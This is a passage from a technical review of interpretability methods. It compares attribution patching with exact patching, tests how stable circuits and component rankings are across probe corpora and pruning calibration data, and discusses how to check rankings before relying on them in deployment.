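Suppose such a feature is 0 on 95% of inputs and between 2 and 3 on the rest. Suppose also that a later part of the network adds a smooth function of the feature to Y, and that this function rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0.5 to 1.5 and is flat elsewhere. No input puts the feature in that range, so attribution patching, the Fisher score and the DGSM are all zero. Yet patching between inputs with the feature on and off changes Y by 1, and if nothing else affects Y, the feature's total index is 1. The inequality does not apply because the feature's distribution has a gap and therefore no finite Poincaré constant.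 This conclusion is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result. The gradient is accurate despite the gap if later layers respond linearly to the feature, and how often they do is an empirical question.

Integrated gradients can detect the smooth rise in this example if the path moves the feature itself through the gap in small enough steps, but they miss jumps. If a patch raises the input to a JumpReLU with threshold 2 from 0 to 3, the feature's output rises from 0 to 3. The derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so its integral is 1 and the jump of 2 is missing. The second-order correction has the same weakness because it requires Y to have continuous second derivatives along the patch. Zhang and Wang leave the size of the error from the autoencoder's own nonlinearity to future work.

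Exact patching of autoencoder features may be practical, because few features are active at once. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token on a layer of 500 neurons. For one prompt pair, a researcher needs to patch only the features active on at least one of the two prompts.

### Comparisons with exact patching

Mueller and colleagues built circuits of many sizes from gradient scores and from exact patching scores, then measured how closely each circuit's output matched the full model's. In the table, 0 is a perfect match. Unless otherwise stated, the methods use activations from paired prompts.

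| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect objects | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG on input embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is slower, so they had to use fewer prompts for it. If so, an approximate score on a larger sample can be more useful than an exact score on a small one. They also point out that exact patching changes one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Replacing paired prompts with mean ablation made edge attribution much worse on GPT-2 small, although the test also used paired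 prompts, which favoured scores computed with them.

These results concern whole circuits, but a method can find good circuits and still estimate individual effects badly. For example, Zhang and Wang found that GIM, a gradient method designed for circuit benchmarks, estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

They also compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range of years with a later year.

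| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | not reported |
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

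The corrections worked well on most tasks but barely helped with factual recall. Integrated gradients did no better there, leaving an error of 63.9% on Pythia-410M. In theory, both methods approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so either the output changes abruptly along the path or most of the error has another cause.

Errors in the size of estimated effects don't necessarily change their ranking. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B's factual recall. Without ties, attribution patching therefore put about 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the same order as exact patching. The highest agreement was on a task where the error on the largest effects was over 50%. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true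 effects. But it ranked a head known to detect repeated names 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. The second-order correction moved it to 12th.

A researcher can correct the rank of a component that ranks too high by patching it exactly, but may never check one that ranks too low. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the unchecked components and compare the average effects of subsets with and without each one. This gives an upper confidence limit, for the same distribution of prompts, on the largest effect that the gradient scores missed.

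Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove errors that recur across prompts. In an example from GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. They estimated these recurring errors from a few prompts on which they had measured effects exactly, then subtracted them from the averages on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, even though they had measurements for only 13% to 18% of the heads.

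The same correction increased the error by 52% on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and they suggest that the errors on those prompts did not represent the errors on others. A correction learned from one set of prompts can therefore fail on others even within a single task.

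## Experiments that change the probe corpus

Different rankings from two probe corpora have three possible explanations. The difference may be sampling noise, which would also appear between two samples from the same source. The network may contain interchangeable components, so that small differences in the data determine which ranks higher. Or the network may really use different components on the two kinds of text. Experiments on real models have produced evidence for all three.

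### Changing the sample but not the source

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact patching effect of each edge (a connection between components) on individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects by edge attribution instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over a corpus reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts is half its mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to separate a strong edge from a weak one. But if two edges have true averages that differ by 5% and their errors are independent, they will appear in the wrong order about 24% of the time. This rises to about 36% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Circuit discovery applies a cutoff to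 these scores, so edges near the cutoff enter or leave the circuit by chance.

To see how the choice of prompts affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and reran the discovery method on each. They also generated new datasets for the same tasks and paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

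| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

These figures are averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes of meaning, even though individual edges fluctuate with the sample. In theory, however, averages over two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as averages over two new samples of the same size, so the gap between the first two rows probably reflects some other difference in the set-up, such as dataset size. The paraphrase row also leaves out subject-verb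 agreement, the simplest of the three tasks. The table gives stronger evidence that resampling alone can change a circuit considerably than evidence about which kind of change matters most.

Some of the circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. For indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the seven discovery settings compared produced circuits of only 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

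*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reran circuit discovery on vision transformers and found that stability rose steadily with the number of images. This is what we would expect if sampling noise caused the instability, but it doesn't rule out interchangeable components. If two components have nearly equal scores, larger samples will more often rank the same one first, even if the network could work with either.

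### Voting across subsamples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use resampling to decide which components belong in a circuit.

1. Delete each example in the corpus with probability p.
2. Run any circuit discovery method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Keep a component if it enters in more than a fraction τ of the runs, allowing for the error in estimating that fraction from 1,000 runs. Leave out all the others, including those with mixed votes.

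The votes also give a guarantee against a small number of edits to the corpus, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose someone makes r edits. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes every edited example, and the discovery method receives the same data as before. A component's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives

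r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise r to 59, but the corpus would have to be large enough for circuit discovery to work on the remaining 1%.

This argument implies that a component will keep its majority of the votes, but its share could still fall below the 95% that the rule requires. For instance, a discovery method might include a component unless one particular example is present. Adding that example to the corpus would cut the component's share of the votes from 100% to 60%, so the rule would leave it out.

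In the image classifier ResNet-101, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet photographs using 34% of the network's channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83% using 70% of the channels. In GPT-2 small, both kinds were perfectly accurate on three language tasks, but the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer edges. The largest improvement was on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, where certified circuits found on the original ImageNet reached 94% accuracy and ordinary ones reached 60%.

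The full network recognises only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so it is surprising that part of it scores 94%. This may be because Anani and colleagues test each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles, so high accuracy on this test doesn't show that a circuit can recognise its class.

They also reran circuit discovery on the shifted images. The certified circuits overlapped more with their ImageNet counterparts than ordinary circuits did with theirs, except on one dataset, where both kinds varied widely. This is useful experimental evidence of stability, but the guarantee itself covers only one changed image, not a new corpus.

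### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept a task fixed and changed the words in it. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it.

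They sorted words into four frequency bands with 703 words each, matched for length. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. They built three independent datasets for each condition and ran ACDC on every dataset in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits. They chose ACDC's threshold on the control condition alone, so it would not favour any band.

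In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more on average than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common ones. From these comparisons alone, a researcher might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found for only one condition mattered specifically for that condition. They started from a core of edges that appeared under all five conditions, added the edges found for only one, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. If the added edges were specific to that condition, accuracy should have risen much more there.

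| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy gain on the edges' own condition | Accuracy gain on the other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

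On the other conditions, the edges gave 81% of the benefit they gave on their own condition in the smallest model, and 93% to 97% in the other models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

Most of the differences between circuits also had little to do with frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits of equal size would share about 56% of their edges if they came from the same frequency band and 54% if from different bands. Only about 1% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in all three of its datasets, compared with 57% to 82% of the core edges.

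The core alone was often inadequate, keeping only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Interchangeable edges would produce this pattern because, if several routes can carry the same information, each run of ACDC may keep a different one. Few edges would then appear in every run, even though each circuit works.

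### Could the test have missed a real difference?

A failure to find specialisation is informative only if the test could have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case where they knew the answer. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied.

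Seven models learned both rules. In six, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP layers damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the two rules used different components. The same discovery and transfer procedure, applied to these six models, produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other, and a circuit's accuracy fell from 0.999 on its own rule to 0.577 on the other.

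This shows that the procedure can detect two entirely separate mechanisms, but partial specialisation would be harder to detect. For the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band, the advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The advantages in the table, 0.016 to 0.028, are statistically significant but close to that limit.

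Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this small advantage to resample ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation and is not significant under mean ablation. Their evidence is weak. Zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, which is larger than under resampling but too variable to be significant. A small specialised contribution therefore remains possible.

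In Pythia-1.4B, whole circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones (92.1% accuracy) than from more common words to rarer ones (71.7%). The circuits for the rarest band had about 28% more edges than those for the most common band, which may explain the difference, but confirming this would require comparing circuits of equal size.

Another test swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the prompt that the residual stream came from at least 94% of the time, as often as in swaps within a band. However, the swaps took place at the layer where they worked best, usually near the end of the network. The residual stream may already contain the answer by then, in which case the swap would succeed whichever mechanism had produced it.

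When the researchers read predictions off the intermediate layers, the models' predictions settled on a rare word after 78% to 90% of the layers and on a common one after 61% to 72%. A model can therefore use the same circuit on two corpora even though the answer appears earlier on one than on the other, which could affect scores that measure each layer's direct contribution to the output.

The main result held on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where a circuit's accuracy on its own band exceeded its accuracy on the others by at most 0.019. This difference remained significant in only one model after correction for multiple tests. But both tasks are narrow, and the method keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so it would not detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions.

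*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested transfer between variants of the same task more widely. Transfer failed in both directions for only seven of 136 pairs of variants.

### Whole layers and single neurons

Changing the task is a larger shift than changing the words, and its effect depends on the size of the components. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest gradient-based scores. A task's circuit was the set of components selected on at least half of its examples. Their specificity gap is the extra accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit instead of another task's.

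| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's selection that belongs to the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 29.4 |

A ranking of heads and layers barely changed from one example to the next, but it was not very informative about the task. MLP layers dominated many of the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks were MLP layers. Ablating a few MLP layers may damage almost any ability, which could hide smaller differences between tasks.

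To look for those differences, Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

The neuron results suggest the opposite. Few neurons recurred across examples, but those that did usually mattered much more to their own task than to others. Sampling noise can't explain this, because ablating neurons selected by noise would not hurt the task they were selected on more than other tasks. Interchangeable neurons can't explain it either, because if other neurons could take over, the ablation would do little harm. The exception was indirect object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. Like neuron circuits, circuits of sparse autoencoder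 features in Gemma-2-2B had high specificity and little consistency between examples.

The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to conserve the total score from layer to layer. It gave the same contrast between layers and neurons, but the two methods' circuits of heads and layers for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Under the original method, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. When rankings from two studies differ, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the corpus or the method caused the difference.

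### Attention heads that matter only on some text

Early work found that important heads are broadly the same across datasets. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed heads one at a time from BERT and from an English-to-French translation model, then repeated the test on data from another domain. The effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) compared head rankings across tasks in a 66-billion-parameter model. The rankings were positively correlated for every pair of tasks, but the correlations with a long reading comprehension task appeared lower.

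Even if the importance of attention heads is moderately correlated across corpora, some heads can be important on one corpus and unimportant on another. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found such a head in Llama 2-7B. Setting its output to zero sharply raised the model's loss on code from GitHub but hardly changed it on Wikipedia articles.

The head's attention pattern explains the difference. An attention head's weights over the tokens always sum to 1, even when the head has no useful output to add. On Wikipedia text, this head put most of its weight on the first token. That token's value vector, which holds the content the head would copy, was close to zero, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream. On code, the head attended to other tokens and made a substantial contribution.

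The head had almost no output on Wikipedia before it was ablated, which rules out redundancy as the reason ablation had so little effect there. If another head had taken over, the ablated head's original output would still have been substantial. Because ablation always replaced the output with zero, the change in the head's score must come from the inputs.

Guo, Pai and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences in which most tokens depended only on the previous one, but certain trigger tokens required the model to copy an earlier token. The attention head contributed at the triggers and almost nothing elsewhere, while the MLP layer handled the ordinary tokens. A head can therefore learn to contribute only where it improves the prediction.

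The researchers chose the Llama head because the condition for its activity was easy to interpret. They found similar behaviour in many other heads, often with less obvious conditions. However, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that the ablation study covered only three heads. The study therefore shows that domain dependence is real, but not how much of a typical ranking it affects.

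Some rankings have been more stable. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model judge which documents answer a question. Seven of the top eight stayed the same when the researchers switched to a different collection of questions. Both collections pair questions with text passages, so this was a much smaller change than moving from articles to code.

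*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared the heads that a vision-language model uses for images in comics and in photographs. The two top-100 lists shared 85 heads, and the same head ranked first in both. But only about a third of the top three to eight heads were the same, so a study that reported five heads could have given a quite different answer on the other corpus.

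The researchers then tested the 15 heads that appeared on only one of the lists. Removing them did no more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. Across six pairs of settings, none of the 12 groups of heads specific to one setting had a detectable effect. But many of these groups were smaller than the groups of shared heads, which makes an effect harder to detect.

### Calibration data in pruning

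Engineers who prune language models face the same problem on a larger scale. To decide what to remove, they score weights on a small sample of text called calibration data, which serves as the probe corpus. They then measure what the pruned model can still do, so their experiments also test whether a change in the ranking affects the pruned model's abilities.

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), the first extensive study of calibration data's effects, concluded that the choice of data can substantially affect the compressed model. Most pruning work had used the web corpus C4. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found that C4 gave consistently robust results but was not the best choice.

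Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B using different calibration texts, each with 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the share of the original model's performance that remained after pruning with SparseGPT.

| Calibration text | General language | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
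| C4 web text | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath, mathematics problems | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds of text | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

The model pruned using C4 kept almost none of its ability to write code, while the one pruned using the mixture kept about half. This difference indicates that the weights selected using the two corpora were not interchangeable. An evaluation limited to common sense would have missed this, because the two models' common-sense scores are nearly equal.

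SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to fit the calibration data, so its results combine the effects of the ranking and the adjustment. Wanda, another method in the study, only removes weights, scoring each one by its size multiplied by the typical size of the activation it receives. With Wanda, switching from C4 to the mixture raised the share of coding performance retained from 1.3% to 14.7% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 8.7% to 46.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the ranking matters even without the adjustment.

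The choice of probe corpus matters more as pruning removes more weights. With SparseGPT, the mixture's average advantage over C4 across all four abilities was 4.6 percentage points when 30% of the weights were removed and 18.8 points at 60%. One likely reason is that the model has spare weights, so several different selections can preserve the same abilities under light pruning, but heavier pruning leaves fewer alternatives.

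These comparisons don't show how many of the removed parts would have changed with a new sample of the same text. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) measured this in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Switching from general text to mathematics problems replaced about a third of the pruned experts when the method removed half of all experts, and 39% to 56% when it removed a quarter. Two unrelated selections would differ by 50% and 75% respectively, so the rankings still had much in common.

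Switching to the new domain had more than three times the effect of resampling in every model. In the word-frequency experiment, by contrast, circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band. The paper also reports that calibrating on text from the target domain restored the pruned model's ability to generate answers, which suggests that the replaced experts were not all interchangeable.

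Larger parts again gave more stable rankings. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that ShortGPT, a method that removes whole layers, selected the same layers when the calibration data changed. SliceGPT, which removes parts of the weight matrices throughout the network, was highly sensitive to the data.

### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing two rankings can't show why they differ. The following tests can, because the three explanations predict different results.

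| Test | Sampling noise | Interchangeable components | Different use of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the ranking again on new samples from one source | It changes about as much as it does between sources | It may change if the scores are close | It changes less than it does between sources |
| Run each corpus's circuit on the other corpus | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | A clear loss |
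| Ablate the components that differ, separately and then together | Little effect either way | Little effect separately, a large effect together | A large effect on one corpus only |

Only the transfer test in the second row identifies a real change in what the network uses. The circuits should be the same size, because a larger one may transfer better due to its size alone. The test should also keep only the selected edges, because including many unselected ones could make two different circuits appear equally good. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each component in the core, the core's accuracy rose from 0.12–0.62 to 0.51–0.99, depending on the model.

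If two heads can replace each other, ablation affects the model's output only when both are removed, so separating noise from interchangeability requires ablating them together. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not ablate several complete circuits together. Their results show that the discovered circuits are interchangeable, but not whether the full model contains independent pathways that can replace one another.

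By these criteria, much of the variation in the bootstrap and word-frequency experiments is sampling noise. Such different circuits also succeed on the same task, which suggests that some edges are interchangeable. The heads found only for comics or only for photographs could belong to either group, because the researchers did not test them together with their possible replacements.

The Llama 2 head, most of the neuron circuits and the loss of coding ability after pruning on web text are evidence that models actually use components differently on different inputs. In these cases the domain or task changed, whereas the word-frequency experiment kept the task and the form of the prompt fixed. This suggests that the kind of change matters more than whether the inputs are new. But the experiments with the most thorough controls used simple tasks and models of at most 1.4 billion parameters,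 and the experiments that showed the clearest effects of domain had fewer controls.

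## Carrying a finding from the probe corpus to deployment

A researcher who ranks components on a probe corpus usually wants to use the result elsewhere, for example to monitor a component in a product or remove it. How safe this is depends on whether the researcher claims that the component matters or that it doesn't.

### Two claims that need different evidence

If ablating a head changes the logit difference by 3 on even one sentence, the head can affect the model's output, and this remains true whatever the input distribution. The head's rank is less certain to carry over, because such sentences may be rare in deployment.

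The claim that a component doesn't matter covers every input the model will receive, so a single input can refute it. Guo, Pai and colleagues studied a Llama 2 head that the model relies on for code. Anyone who tested that head only on Wikipedia articles would have judged it removable.

Attention heads are commonly inactive on some inputs but not others. Across 14 language models, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* set more than 12% of attention heads to zero on average and kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within 1% of the original. But the study chose the heads separately for each input, so an engineer can't expect the same result from deleting a fixed 12% of heads.

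Most practical uses of a ranking depend on the low scores. Pruning removes the components at the bottom, and an auditor who studies only the top 20 heads assumes the others can be ignored.

### The arithmetic of rare inputs

Suppose component A shifts the output by 20 on one input in 100,000 and has no effect on the rest, while component B shifts it by 0.1 on every input. The mean squared effect is 400/100,000, or 0.004, for A and 0.01 for B. B ranks higher by a factor of 2.5, even though A's effect on the rare input is 200 times as large as B's. If the components are ranked by mean absolute effect instead, B leads by a factor of 500.

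These are the true averages, and a corpus of 10,000 inputs won't reproduce them. It has a 90% chance of containing no input on which A acts, in which case A scores zero. If it contains one, A scores 0.04 and ranks above B, so the estimate is never close to the true value of 0.004. The researcher needs about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one on which A acts. A product that handles 10 million requests a day would receive about 100 such inputs daily.

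A researcher who sees no effect in n inputs can still put an upper limit on how common the effect is. If its true frequency is π, the chance of missing it in all n inputs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the exact upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for medical trials with no adverse events. After 10,000 inputs without an effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that its frequency is below 0.0003. But if the effect could be as large as 20 when it occurs, that frequency would still allow a mean squared effect of 0.12, which is 12 times B's score.

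The 3/n limit applies to a single component. To dismiss 1,000 components with 95% confidence in all of them at once, the researcher can divide the 5% risk equally among them, which raises the limit for each to about 10/n.

It also assumes the inputs are independent draws from the deployment distribution. If a component's effect depends only on the template, 10,000 prompts built from the 15 templates for indirect object identification provide only 15 independent tests. Even if those templates were a random sample of the phrasings people use, the limit would be 18%.

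Extrapolation can sometimes estimate the risk of events too rare to appear in a sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to draw out a harmful response, even when the model usually refused. They fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A researcher could try the same with a component's largest effects. However, the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and it only works if the largest effects in the sample show a trend that can be extended. Component A has an effect of zero on every ordinary input, so its scores on those inputs can't be used to predict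 the 20.

### Testing a ranking

Researchers have several ways to test a ranking before relying on it.

| Test | Extra cost | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for each domain | None, if the corpus has domain labels | A component matters in one domain more than in another | Domains outside the corpus |
| Reweighting to the deployment mix | No new runs, but larger sampling error | The ranking expected under that mix | Inputs that the corpus lacks |
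| Searching for inputs with a large effect | About 80 seconds of GPU time per attempt | A component can matter | How often it matters, and everything if the search fails |
| Worst-case scores | Hundreds to tens of thousands of inputs | Failures that an average hides | Inputs rarer than the chosen percentile |
| Proof over a region of inputs | Minutes to hours per circuit | Components don't matter anywhere in the region | Every input outside the region |

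The easiest first step is to score each domain separately before pooling. If a component has a mean squared effect of 1 on code and 0 elsewhere, and code makes up 2% of the corpus, its pooled score is 0.02. Its score on code alone is 1, so ranking components by their highest domain score would help researchers notice it. However, each domain score rests on fewer inputs. Dividing 10,000 inputs equally among ten domains makes the standard errors about three times as large and raises the limit on the frequency of an unseen effect from 0.0003 to 0.003 in each domain.

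Reweighting multiplies each input's contribution by its density ratio. In the earlier example, the weights are 0.4 for news, 1.67 for code and 1.5 for dialogue. The effective sample size, n divided by the average squared weight, is a common estimate of how much information remains after reweighting. For 10,000 inputs in this example, it is about 7,300. If only 1% of the corpus were code and half the product's inputs were code, it would be about 400, because the 100 code inputs would supply half the total weight.

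The expected mix may also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) trained 81 models on real user prompts and tested them under 192 shifts over time, between user groups and between regions. Performance fell most often when the test prompts came from different groups or regions. A researcher who saves each input's effects and domain label can reweight the effects as traffic changes, without running the model again.

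### Susceptibilities

Reweighting gives the ranking for one chosen mix. A susceptibility instead measures how strongly a component responds when the data shift slightly towards another source. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the term from physics, where it describes how a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

Their method treats the network's weights as uncertain. Settings of the weights w near the trained values receive a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L is the average loss on the original data and nβ controls how strongly the probability favours low losses. The researcher then imagines replacing a small fraction h of the data with text from another source. For a component C, let φ be the rise in the original loss when C's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. The susceptibility is

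χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov( φ, L′ − L )

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the settings of the weights, L′ is the loss on the new source, and the derivative is taken at h = 0. The two forms are equal because a small h multiplies the probability of each setting by about exp(−nβh(L′ − L)), up to a constant. This lowers the average of φ if the settings with a high φ are also the ones that do worse on the new source.

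The second form makes the susceptibility practical to estimate, because it involves only the original data's distribution over weights.

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small gradient steps with added noise, which produces a sample of nearby settings.
2. At each setting, record φ, L and L′.
3. Compute the covariance and reverse its sign.

A component with a single weight illustrates what the sign of the susceptibility means. Let w be the weight's displacement from its trained value, and let the loss be L = w²/2 on the original data and L′ = kw²/2 on the new source. If w is normal with mean 0 and variance s², the susceptibility is −(k − 1)s⁴/2. It is negative when k > 1, which means that moving the weight raises the loss more on the new source than on the original data.

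The new source can be as small as one token in one context, which gives a per-token susceptibility. Averaging these values over a collection of text gives the susceptibility to that collection, so a researcher can compute them once and reuse them for many shifts. After centring the values for each component, Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token.

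They tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. They computed each head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then looked for the patterns that accounted for most of the variation. One pattern accounted for 95% of it in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads in a layer responded very similarly. The small remaining variation still separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from the others.

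Susceptibilities don't predict how an ablation ranking will change in deployment. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between per-token susceptibilities and the change in loss after ablation. One reason to expect a difference is that a deployed model has fixed weights, while a susceptibility describes how a distribution over weights would respond to new data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) adds that this response doesn't measure what happens when training continues. Susceptibilities, like Hart and Gremaud's local perturbations, also cover only small changes from a starting point, although *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) estimates them at starting points other than the training distribution.

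A large susceptibility to legal text is therefore a reason to check a ranking by running the ablation on legal text. *Patterning* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead use susceptibilities to connect changes in training data with changes in a model. *Patterning in Practice* applies them to removing biases from reward models, which score other models' responses during training.

### Searching for inputs

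A researcher who suspects that a low-ranked component matters on some inputs can search for such an input. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searches for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen sparse autoencoder feature. Its algorithm builds prompts by adding likely tokens, keeps several different groups of prompts so that they don't all converge on one idea, and then replaces tokens, guided partly by gradients. The researcher would then ablate the feature on the prompts found to test whether it is important as well as active.

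One search took about 80 seconds on a single GPU. This is practical for a few suspicious features, but searching once for each of the roughly 16,000 features in one layer of the model would take about 15 days on that GPU.

Failing to find a prompt that strongly activates a feature is weak evidence that none exists. Over 486 features, ADAPT found a more strongly activating prompt than an older gradient method, GCG, on 70.4%. On the other 29.6%, GCG found a stronger prompt that ADAPT had missed. GCG runs from the same starting prompt also typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the highest value in a reference dataset.

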